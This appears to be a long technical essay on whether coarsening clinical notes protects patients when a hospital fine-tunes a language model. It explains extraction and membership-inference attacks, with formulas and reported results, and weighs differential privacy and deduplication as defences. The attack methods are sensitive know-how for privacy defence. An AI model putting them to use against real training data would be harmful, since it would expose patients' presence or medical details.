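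The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but new ones appeared. The researchers had to delete addresses and retrain four times before the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. They also trained five control models without deleting anything, and in every comparison the models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start.

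In a second experiment, by contrast, Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of email addresses in the training data, and the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. In 41 of 45 comparisons, training on additional addresses also made the model reveal more of those already in the smaller dataset.

So coarsening nearly every address in the notes could either protect or expose the few left unchanged. The experiments also generated text differently. Deletion exposed new addresses when the model always chose its most probable next token, whereas additions raised the risk when it sampled at random. Both experiments used only email addresses, and neither replaced them with broader values. It is safest for a hospital to treat every note the same way and, after any change, to test for leaks about all its patients, including those whose notes it did not touch.

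### Facts the base model learned earlier

Coarse notes do not protect personal details that the base model had already learned from the web. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) extracted email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles that had appeared in English web pages. The attacks also worked when the researchers translated the text preceding these details into Italian, Spanish, French or German. Success dropped sharply when they paraphrased that text, even in English. A filter that the hospital has tested only in English could therefore miss a leak in another language.

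Fine-tuning can also make older training data extractable. Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses were not extractable just after the model trained on them, but became extractable when it later trained on similar text. In some settings, this happened with up to a third of the memorised addresses. The trigger was usually overlapping text, such as a shared first name. When they removed the overlapping text from the later training data, 167 of 177 such addresses were no longer extractable. Replacing patients' names with placeholders may therefore also prevent some of this delayed extraction, since it removes many of the triggers, although the study did not test placeholders.

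### How much apparent leakage is guessing

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are not memorisation at all. If a prompt contains the name John Smith, a model can guess johnsmith@gmail.com without ever having seen it. They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained:

overlap = longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer ÷ length of the answer

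For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that shares its first nine digits with a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9.

The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages on public web text from the models' training data. Given the 100 tokens before an email address, the largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses correctly. The average overlap was 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures. Among cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Phone numbers showed the same pattern. When the prompt gave little more than a name, about 80% of the addresses the models recovered were Gmail addresses, mostly in common formats based on the name. The models also completed some addresses that were not in their training data.

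Luo and colleagues conclude that the privacy risk is much smaller than earlier work suggested. Their conclusion is plausible for web text that a general model is trained on once or twice. But they did not study fine-tuning, which the hospital is doing, and the evidence on fine-tuning is different.

Furukawa and Oprea designed their study to distinguish details a model memorised during fine-tuning from details it could guess. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the users invented identities, and extended each question into a conversation in which the assistant used the invented details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. They attacked the model before and after fine-tuning it on these conversations. Because the details were invented, the difference in attack success shows what the model learned from the conversations. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B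 on the medical data, where an attack succeeds if the right answer is among its top 50 guesses.

| Detail | Attacker knows | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Name only | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City | Name and the rest of the record | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | Name only | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Email address | Name and the rest of the record | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Birth date | Name only | 0% | 0.2% |
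| Birth date | Name and the rest of the record | 0% | 2.6% |

Guessing could therefore account for about half of the email addresses that the attack recovered from a name alone, but not the rest, so Luo and colleagues' argument reduces the estimate without eliminating it. The part due to fine-tuning also tended to grow with model size. With five guesses and a summary of the user's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points in a 7-billion one and 13.8 points in a 14-billion one.

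The argument that models can guess leaked values from cues hardly affects the results of Zhao and colleagues. Nobody can guess an invented drug name from a patient's name, and before fine-tuning the models ranked the true drug names about as well as chance. Nearly all of the 12.22 bits must therefore have come from the training records. Cues can explain many leaked email addresses, but not leaks of the rare medical facts that a hospital has most reason to protect.

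Anyone judging a claim about coarsened data needs to know how much the base model could already guess before it was trained on that data. Suppose a hospital reports that an attack used to find 16% of its patients' email addresses and now finds 8%. If the base model could already guess 8%, the hospital has removed all the leakage its notes caused, rather than half.

A model can sometimes guess a coarse value, such as a person's city, without any information about that person. Before fine-tuning, the model's 50 guesses for each of the invented people included the right city 11% of the time. This figure excludes New York and Los Angeles, which the model guessed for almost everyone.

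A low extraction rate can also understate the danger. When Furukawa and Oprea gave the model a user's age and other background details, it produced the birth date within 50 guesses only 1.5% of the time. Someone who knows a user's age on a particular day could do better without the model, because there are only about 365 possible birth dates and 50 guesses would include the right one about 14% of the time. The hospital should compare an attack on its model with this kind of guessing as well as with an attack on the base model.

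### What nobody has tested

Furukawa and Oprea also trained models on conversations in which Presidio had replaced personal details with placeholders, but they did not report attacks on those models, so their results show how the replacement affected the models' usefulness but not whether it reduced extraction. The models' ability to predict unseen replies hardly changed. But when a task required personal details that the user had just supplied, only 64% of the medical replies and 85% of the legal ones were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for ordinary training. A model trained on "born in the 1980s" might likewise write the decade in a letter when the doctor had given it the exact date. This is another reason to have ordinary software insert such details after the model has drafted the letter.

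No published experiment appears to have coarsened training text to several levels and then attacked the resulting language models. *Say Something Else* (2026) compares value generalisation with deletion and fictional substitutes across seven models. Value generalisation had the lowest average score for privacy and usefulness combined, at 0.664, compared with 0.694 for no protection, 0.730 for deletion and 0.764 for fictional substitutes. Follow-up questions also weakened it most. But these scores do not measure extraction of training data. They show a risk of relying on vague answers in conversation, where someone can ask for more detail, but a model trained only on coarse notes has no further detail from those notes to reveal.

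The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant invented patients in a set of notes, train one model on their exact birth dates and another on ten-year bands, and rank each true date against all 29,200 possibilities. A model that had memorised every exact date would score 14.8 bits. A model that had perfectly memorised the bands, but could not tell which date within a band was correct, would average about 4.4 bits, with 3 from knowing the band and 1.4 from ranking the dates within it at random. An average well above 4.4 would mean that the training data still contained precise dates or clues to them.

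## Why membership inference can still succeed

Suppose the hospital has trained its model on coarse notes, and nobody can extract the woman's birth date or diagnosis from the model. Her neighbour, who already knows both, may still be able to find out whether her note was among the 5,000 training notes. The neighbour needs only some sign that the model learned from her note.

### A test between two hypotheses

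*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) treats membership inference as a choice between the hypothesis that the model was trained with the record and the hypothesis that it was trained without it. The attacker queries the model and decides which hypothesis better fits the model's answers.

The simplest test uses the loss, L, which is low for text that the model predicts well. The attacker picks a cutoff γ and flags a note x as a member if:

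L(x) < γ

A single loss cutoff works badly because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the hospital's model has a loss of 400 bits on the woman's note and 200 bits on a routine note about a pensioner from another hospital. A cutoff of 300 bits would wrongly flag the pensioner's note as training data and miss the woman's.

A reference model that never saw the hospital's notes, such as the public model the hospital started from, can correct for this. The attacker subtracts its loss and flags the note if:

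L(x) − L_ref(x) < γ

If the reference model has a loss of 500 bits on the woman's note and 205 on the pensioner's, the differences are −100 and −5, and the woman now stands out.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that replaces the reference model with 100 slightly different versions of the text, made by swapping single words. The attack subtracts the average loss on these versions from the loss on the original text. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on three kinds of text and measured what share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1%.

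| Attack | News summaries | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Public GPT-2 as reference | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Slightly altered versions of the text | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Reference model trained on text from the same source | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

The last attack was the strongest, but it needs a supply of very similar text. A stranger would struggle to find thousands of discharge notes from the same region, whereas a former employee might have them.

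With more computing power, an attacker can train many reference models, some with the note and some without. Their losses form two distributions, and the attacker compares how well each explains the loss of the real model:

likelihood ratio = p(loss | trained with the note) ÷ p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the losses average 400 bits when the training data includes the woman's note and 500 when it doesn't, and both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. A loss of 420 would then be about 1,800 times as likely if the model had trained on her note.

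In this invented example, replacing her birth date with a decade withholds 11.8 bits, so the gap between the averages might shrink from 100 bits to 88. If the hospital also generalises her postcode, job and diagnosis, and the gap falls to 60 bits, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% would still succeed about 75% of the time on a note like hers. The gap would have to shrink to 20 bits for the success rate to fall to 9%.

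Attacks that need less computation are improving too. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one pass of the text through the fine-tuned model and one through the original. It focuses on words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. For example, the model might rank "insulin" first where the woman's note has "agalsidase", but give "agalsidase" a much higher probability than it did before fine-tuning. Coarsening dates and postcodes doesn't remove that clue. Hallinan and colleagues found that even attackers who see only generated text tend to do better if they collect more of it.

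### Presence is a separate secret

Biskup and colleagues' inference control protects the values in a record, and their running example assumes that the partner knows the record exists. The woman may be an engineer, a lawyer, a dancer or a writer, but in all four cases she has a row in the database.

To hide her presence in the data, the hospital would have to add a fifth state, "no record", and declare the other four a secret set. The partner must then never be able to rule out "no record". Releasing even "any occupation" would break that rule, as "professional" would, because any true statement about her record reveals that she has one. Generalising her occupation further therefore cannot hide her presence. The only safe reply is one that the software would also give about a woman who had never been a patient. Similarly, a language model would have to behave almost identically whether or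 not it had trained on her note, which is the aim of differential privacy.

Being in the records of a clinic for metabolic disorders discloses a diagnosis even if every note says only "a medical condition", because the neighbour knows what the clinic treats. Long and colleagues describe an earlier case in genetics, where researchers showed that someone who had a person's genome could use a study's published statistics to tell whether that person had taken part. Those statistics summarised whole groups of people, so they were coarser than any band the hospital would use. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from its public websites.

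### Testing the coarse version of a note

An attacker who has the original note can coarsen it too. The hospital should use one fixed hierarchy to avoid overlapping bands, but then anyone who knows the hierarchy can turn "14 March 1986" into "1980s" and test the result. Keeping the hierarchy secret helps only a little, because an attacker could try all 36 combinations of levels in the earlier example. The attacker must also try them on people known not to be in the training data, since the best of many attempts can look like a match even for them. Free text is harder to reproduce if a language model chose the replacements phrase by phrase.

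Work on images suggests that an attacker can benefit from knowing how the training data was altered. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked classifiers whose training images had been altered at random. When the attacker knew which technique had been used and trained reference models the same way, the attack was up to five times as successful. The advantage disappeared when several techniques were combined, probably because the attacker could not reproduce so much randomness. Generalising values with a fixed hierarchy adds no randomness, so it would not hinder an attacker in this way.

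It is less clear how much an attacker loses by testing the original note instead of the generalised one. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) changed a small fraction of the words in training texts. Attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. A hospital might conclude that generalising a note hides it from anyone who has only the original.

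Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found that an attack can label an article as a member of the training data when the model was trained only on near copies of it. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles. In some runs they left out a particular article but included near copies, such as the same agency story in another newspaper. They set the attack to a false-positive rate of 1% using runs without the near copies. When the near copies were included, the attack labelled 99.7% of the left-out articles as members.

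Differences in training and in the attacks probably explain the contrast. Duan and colleagues studied models that had been trained on each text about once, among billions of words, and had memorised little of it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model and trained reference models to set a separate cutoff for each article. The hospital is also fine-tuning, so Liu and colleagues' result is more relevant.

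A coarse note is usually a near copy of the original. Liu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing every run of five consecutive tokens:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

A 500-token note contains 496 five-token runs. If the hospital replaces ten single tokens that are far apart, it changes 50 runs, and the coarse note's similarity to the original is 446 ÷ 546, or 82%. With 20 replacements, it is 66%. In an experiment on news articles, the attack flagged 92% of originals that were left out of the training data but had near copies in it that were 50–70% similar, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The neighbour might therefore succeed with the original note, even without knowing the hierarchy. The news experiment may exaggerate the danger, because an article could have several near copies in the training data, while the hospital would train on one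 coarse version of each note.

Thorough rewording offers more protection. When Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the original, the attack flagged 10% of the left-out articles, compared with a nominal 5%. But the protection weakened with more training. After several passes over a different news collection, an attack could usually detect whether a GPT-2 model had been trained on paraphrases of an article, with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

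Near copies can also cast suspicion on people who were never patients. If another patient's coarse note closely resembles the record of a woman treated elsewhere, the attack may flag her. Such mistakes make the attack less reliable, but they can still harm her if her employer believes the result.

### Words that only one patient's notes contain

Replacing the identifiers in a clinical note leaves the rest of the note unique. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, studied this in the discharge summaries of 795 patients. About 60% of the distinct words occurred in only one patient's summaries, and half of the patients had more than 20 such words. These can be ordinary words, such as the paper's example, "vertebra", which would single out a patient if no other patient's summaries mentioned one.

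They fine-tuned three models that learn by predicting hidden words in a text. In ordinary training, the software chose the hidden words at random. For a second set of models, they first replaced direct identifiers with "X". For a third set, they left the text intact, but the software never hid direct identifiers or words unique to one patient, so the models were never trained to predict them. Although none of these methods is value generalisation, the third comes closest in purpose because it stops a model from learning to produce details that belong to a single person.

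The attack counted how many of each patient's unique words a model predicted, and flagged patients with high counts. It requires the original summaries because it was designed for a hospital checking its own model. The table shows the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | No protection | Direct identifiers replaced | Unique words never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
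| DistilRoBERTa | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

On RoBERTa Large, the biggest of the three models, placeholders reduced the share only from 31% to 27%. On BERT, the attack worked better with placeholders than without them.

What 27% means for a patient depends on how likely her presence seemed beforehand:

new odds = old odds × true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate

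In the hospital's region, 5,000 of the 500,000 residents are in the training data, so a stranger would put the chance that a given resident is among them at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the stranger's estimate to about 21%. A neighbour who saw the ambulance and already put the chance at 30% would end up 92% sure. If the unique words were protected, a flag would raise the stranger's estimate only to about 2% and the neighbour's to about 50%.

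Boutet and colleagues' sample is too small to show whether placeholders make the attack more successful at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the attack on RoBERTa Large found 21.5% of members after they replaced direct identifiers with placeholders, compared with 0.6% with no protection. But even if all 795 patients had been non-members, 0.1% of them would be less than one person, so the cutoff must exclude every non-member. The result therefore depends entirely on the highest-scoring non-member. One non-member whose summary contained many unique but predictable words could push the cutoff above almost every member.

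The 1% column has a milder form of the same problem. The paper does not state how many of the patients were non-members, but if half were, 1% of them is about four people. That is too few for the difference between 31% and 27% to be strong evidence. The drop to 2% is more convincing because the attack's success also falls at a false-positive rate of 10%, from 46% of members found with placeholders to 12% with the unique words protected.

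A more serious reservation about the method is that the attack looks only for unique words, which the protected models never learned to predict. An attack based on the loss over the whole summary might do better.

Even so, before training, the hospital can list every word that appears in only one patient's notes and replace as many as possible with broader terms that other notes also contain. In a test with 50,000 documents, compiling the list took 0.3% as long as the fine-tuning.

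### When coarsening does help

Long and colleagues explain that the attack fails when other records would have influenced the model in the same way. If ten records become identical after coarsening, removing the woman's leaves nine that have nearly the same effect on the model. Models trained with and without her record then have overlapping losses on it.

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, tested this on tabular data. Their software sorts records into groups of at least k that a model treats alike, and gives everyone in a group the same quasi-identifiers. It copies these from one real record in the group, rather than using a range such as "31–34", so that ordinary training software can read them. The result is k-anonymous, but the method is not value generalisation in the strict sense, because the copied values may be false for the other people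 in the group.

The attack was tested on classifiers trained to predict loan outcomes and the income bracket of people in a census. Half of the test cases were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and classifier | k | Attack accuracy | Classifier's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, random forest | 100 | 67% → 51% | 92% → 92% |
| Loans, neural network | 200 | 54% → 50% | 95% → 92% |
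| Census, random forest | 100 | 58% → 50% | 83% → 81% |
| Census, neural network | 50 | 53% → 50% | 89% → 81% |

The random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, lost no accuracy on the loan data. But the method failed on shoppers' purchase data, which had many fields and few similar records. Even with k at 2, the classifier's accuracy was at most 24%, compared with 66% on the original data. Discharge notes are much more like the purchase data than the loan data.

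An attack accuracy of 51% can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identified 2% of members with certainty and called everyone else a non-member. It would also be right 51% of the time, and at the hospital it would expose 100 patients. Goldsteen and colleagues' attack was less reliable about the people it flagged, since only about half of the records it flagged as members in the loan data were members, but they give no results for a more cautious cutoff. They also do not say whether the attacker tested the original values or the replacements. If the attacker tested the originals, one who reproduced the grouping might do better.

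Protection for classifiers may not carry over to models that write text. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same news texts for two tasks, sorting articles into categories and generating text. Every model had seen paraphrases of the target article, and the attack had to determine whether the model had also seen the article itself. The attack's AUROC was 0.53 for sorting, close to chance, and 1.00 for generation. A classifier can learn the right category from the paraphrases, so the original adds almost nothing. A model that generates text can still lower its loss by learning the original's exact words. With natural near copies of news articles, the AUROC for generation was 0.75. Coarse notes that are similar but not identical may therefore do little to hide one another's presence in the training data.

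Coarsening may also help by leaving the model less detail to fit. Rahmani and colleagues showed that an attack on an image classifier found far fewer members when the classifier fitted its training images less closely. A classifier trained on unaltered images was right on 100% of its training images and 77% of new ones, and the attack found 19.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When the images were cropped, mirrored and otherwise altered during training, accuracy was 95% on training images and 89% on new ones, and the attack found only 0.18% of members. Stopping the training early also defeated the attack, but the classifier was less accurate.

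A good average fit does not protect everyone. Long and colleagues attacked models that performed about equally well on training data and new data, and found unusual records that were still vulnerable. Five belonged to patients in a cancer dataset. The attack flagged these patients as present in only a few percent of the models, but about 89% of those detections were correct. For one person in a census dataset, querying their own record revealed nothing, but querying related records revealed the person's presence in roughly 15% of the models. An attacker may therefore not need the woman's exact note if the model's responses to similar notes reveal that hers was in the training data.

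Finally, generalisation hides membership only if many people outside the training data also fit the description. By the earlier estimate, about 12 women in the region fit the woman's generalised description. If ten of them are in the training data, the notes satisfy 10-anonymity for that description. But an attacker who detects those ten records and can tell how many there are knows that each of the 12 women has about an 83% chance of having been a patient. If 1,000 women fitted the description, the chance would be 1%.

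### Confirming a single value

An attacker may already know that the woman's note was in the data and want to check one detail. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, tested this by training Pythia models, a family of open models, on sentences containing personal details. The attacker saw each sentence with one detail blanked out and had to tell the true value from a random value of the same type.

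The best attack tested compares the candidate value with five plausible alternatives. It inserts each value into the sentence and measures how well the model predicts the words that follow. After one pass through the training data, the 1-billion-parameter model was the most vulnerable, with an AUROC of 0.62. The attack confirmed 11% of true values at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is a weak result, but the attack became stronger with each further pass.

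Broad values were no harder to confirm than precise ones. The table shows the best AUROC for several types of detail in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

| More precise detail | AUROC | Broader detail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.58 | Age | 0.60 |
| Job title | 0.56 | Job area | 0.65 |
| Street | 0.64 | City | 0.69 |

Satvaty and colleagues suggest that details with few possible values are easier to confirm because the model can concentrate its probability on a few options. The evidence is weak, since they found only a small correlation that could easily be due to chance, and they compared different kinds of detail rather than the same fact at several levels of precision. Still, the results give no reason to expect "1980s" to be harder to confirm than an exact date.

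### How strong the attacks are on large models

Researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models at all. The disagreement is mostly about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 2024 Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUROC stayed below 0.6 except on computer code. They attributed the low scores partly to the huge amount of training text and to the models having seen it only about once. They also pointed out that member and non-member texts overlap. In biomedical articles outside the training data, an average of 41% of seven-word runs also appeared in the training data.

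Some earlier attacks had looked much better because the tests were flawed. A common test used old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a classifier that only counted words, and never queried the language model, found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% by detecting the age of the articles.

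Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test by taking a model partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training texts, so those the model had already seen should not differ systematically from those it had not yet seen. In this test, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance against Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

A stronger attack can do better, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each likelihood-ratio attack. After one pass through a dataset of the usual size for the model, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Repeated passes made the models more vulnerable. The AUROC for one model rose from 0.57 after the first pass to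 0.80 after the tenth.

Wang and colleagues did not test this attack because it requires so much computing power, so their results do not contradict it. Attacks on pretraining data that use little computing power mostly fail when the comparison is fair, and those that use a lot have moderate success.

This offers the hospital little reassurance, because it is fine-tuning a model on only 5,000 notes and will probably go through them several times. In the news experiment by Liu and colleagues, which also involved fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87 for articles without near copies. Ilić and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models pose substantially greater privacy risks than researchers had thought. Hayes and colleagues also found that models reveal more about longer texts and about texts they saw late in training, which is relevant here because discharge notes can be long and fine-tuning comes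 last.

The hospital also cannot rely on a test that finds no extractable text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Yet the model was very unlikely to reproduce any of those 713. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

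## Adding differential privacy and removing duplicates

To hide the woman's presence in the training data, the hospital can add differential privacy, which sets a numerical limit on how much her note can affect the trained model.

### A limit on what one record can change

Suppose the hospital could train its model on all 5,000 notes, a dataset called D, or on the same notes without hers, called D′. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many different models. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results:

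Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means her note can hardly change the odds of any result. The δ term allows for a small chance of failure, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each note in full with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001. With 5,000 notes, it would have about a 5% chance of publishing at least one.

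The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let O be the set of models that would lead the neighbour's attack to flag the woman. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

These are rates for one patient over many training runs, but averaging over patients gives the same limit. The table leaves out δ. Its last column assumes a neighbour first put the chance that the woman was a patient at 30%, and shows how sure the neighbour could become after a flag.

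| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives | Neighbour's belief after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 54% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 30% | 99.9% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a 1% false-positive rate the formula gives an upper limit of 2,981% on the true-positive rate. This rules out nothing, because no rate can exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is barely more restrictive.

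Unlike inference control, differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the attacker knows. The guarantee covers everything anyone can compute from the trained model, including every answer and score, so it still holds if the hospital publishes the weights. It does not prevent attribute inference, such as working out the patient's diagnosis from a drug she is known to take.

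### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which lists the changes to the model's internal numbers that would lower the loss fastest. DP-SGD changes this in three ways.

The software first calculates a separate gradient for each note and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the woman's note has a gradient of length 8, because the model gave "agalsidase" a low probability. The software divides that whole gradient by 8, but leaves a routine note's gradient of length 0.5 as it is. After clipping, no note can move the batch's total by more than 1.

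The software then adds random noise to the total, enough to obscure a contribution of that size, and divides by the number of notes in the batch. The noise does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch gives a more accurate average. Zhao and colleagues used batches of about 512 records.

Finally, a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for the whole run. ε rises with the number of updates, because each one reveals a little more, and falls as more noise is added. Choosing each batch at random also lowers ε, because an attacker cannot tell which updates used the woman's note. In practice, a developer chooses ε and δ first, then uses the accountant to calculate how much noise is needed.

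### Low leakage without a formal limit

At ε = 8, Zhao and colleagues measured hardly more leakage than without fine-tuning, although the formula gives no useful limit on membership inference. Leakage stayed low even for canaries that appeared 64 times.

The privacy accountant calculates a bound for a much stronger attacker than the neighbour, one who knows every other note and sees every noisy update. The bound must also hold for the most exposed record possible. In practice, real notes share much of their content, and outsiders usually see only the finished model.

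Extraction is also harder than membership inference, because the attacker has to find the right value among many. The same inequality limits the chance of extraction too. If the model isn't trained on the woman's note, a stranger has a 1 in 29,200 chance of guessing her birth date. Leaving δ aside, training on the note with ε = 8 can raise that chance to at most 2,981 in 29,200, or about 10%. For someone who already knows the decade she was born in, the limit is 82%. McKenna and colleagues point out that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, yet earlier studies found even larger values effective against attacks that reconstruct training data.

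A low measurement shows only that particular attacks failed on particular records. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2. When given 50-token openings from about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that this test probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorised. A hospital that trains with ε = 8 can report that the attacks it tried failed, but it can't claim that differential privacy hides who was in the data.

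### One note, one patient or one sentence

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. So far each patient has had one note, but suppose the woman has been admitted 20 times. If the hospital protects each note with ε = 1, removing her from the data means removing 20 notes, and the limits multiply:

ε for the patient = number of notes × ε for each note

Three notes give ε = 3, which allows a true-positive rate of about 20% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Twenty notes give ε = 20, which provides no useful limit. δ also grows with the number of notes.

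Protecting single sentences is weaker still, since a long note may mention her diagnosis in several of them. A developer can therefore report a small ε by choosing a small unit. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For text that appeared in seven sequences, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14.

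To protect patients, the hospital can clip the combined gradient of all the woman's notes, so that together they count as one record. It can also limit the number of notes per patient. Either way, the effective size of the dataset is the number of patients. Neither method fully protects a family. If the notes of the woman, her father and her sister all mention that the father has Fabry disease, that fact has the influence of three patients.

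Like coarse notes, private fine-tuning does nothing about details that the base model memorised earlier.

### What private training costs

Training with differential privacy needs far more data than a hospital has. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels, then predicted how best to use a given amount of computing power. For 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Beyond a certain point, more computing power hardly helped unless they also had data from more people or accepted a larger ε. They suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally with ε of about 10 might take data from a billion people.

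VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, and each update averaged over about 518,000 sequences, roughly 100 times as many as the hospital has notes. Even so, it performed much worse than Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a sensible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
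| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

The hospital has an easier task, because its base model can already write. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still often performs clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and cites losses of several points on standard language tests. Such tests may also miss false statements, the most serious problem for a hospital. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write articles from the titles and used another model to check each claim against the original article. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct.

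| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics were newer than the base model, so it could learn about them only from the new articles. At ε = 8, it apparently learned nothing useful about them. The privately trained models often predicted the science articles better than the ordinarily trained model did, but they made fewer correct claims. A hospital that checked only how well its model predicted unseen notes could miss this drop in correct claims.

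Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. Their training set was tiny, which makes private training especially hard, but the hospital's training set is also tiny.

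Differentially private training suppresses rare facts whether or not they are personal. If only one patient in the training data takes agalsidase, training that hides whether her note was included also prevents the model from learning much about the drug from that note.

### Why repeated text is easier to memorise

Removing duplicates has much smaller drawbacks than adding differential privacy. Each copy of a note adds its own term to the training loss, so memorising a note with 20 copies reduces the total loss 20 times as much as memorising a note that appears once. Differentially private training clips each copy's gradient separately, so the 20 copies together can still change the model 20 times as much as a single note.

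In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition affects memorisation by planting biographies, book passages and other texts in the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They randomised how often each text appeared, so differences in memorisation must come from the repetition. The table shows the AUROC of the best membership inference attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

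| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Book passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same number of copies also left a weaker trace in a dataset of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The model did not retain the planted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more than usual when they appeared only in the last quarter.

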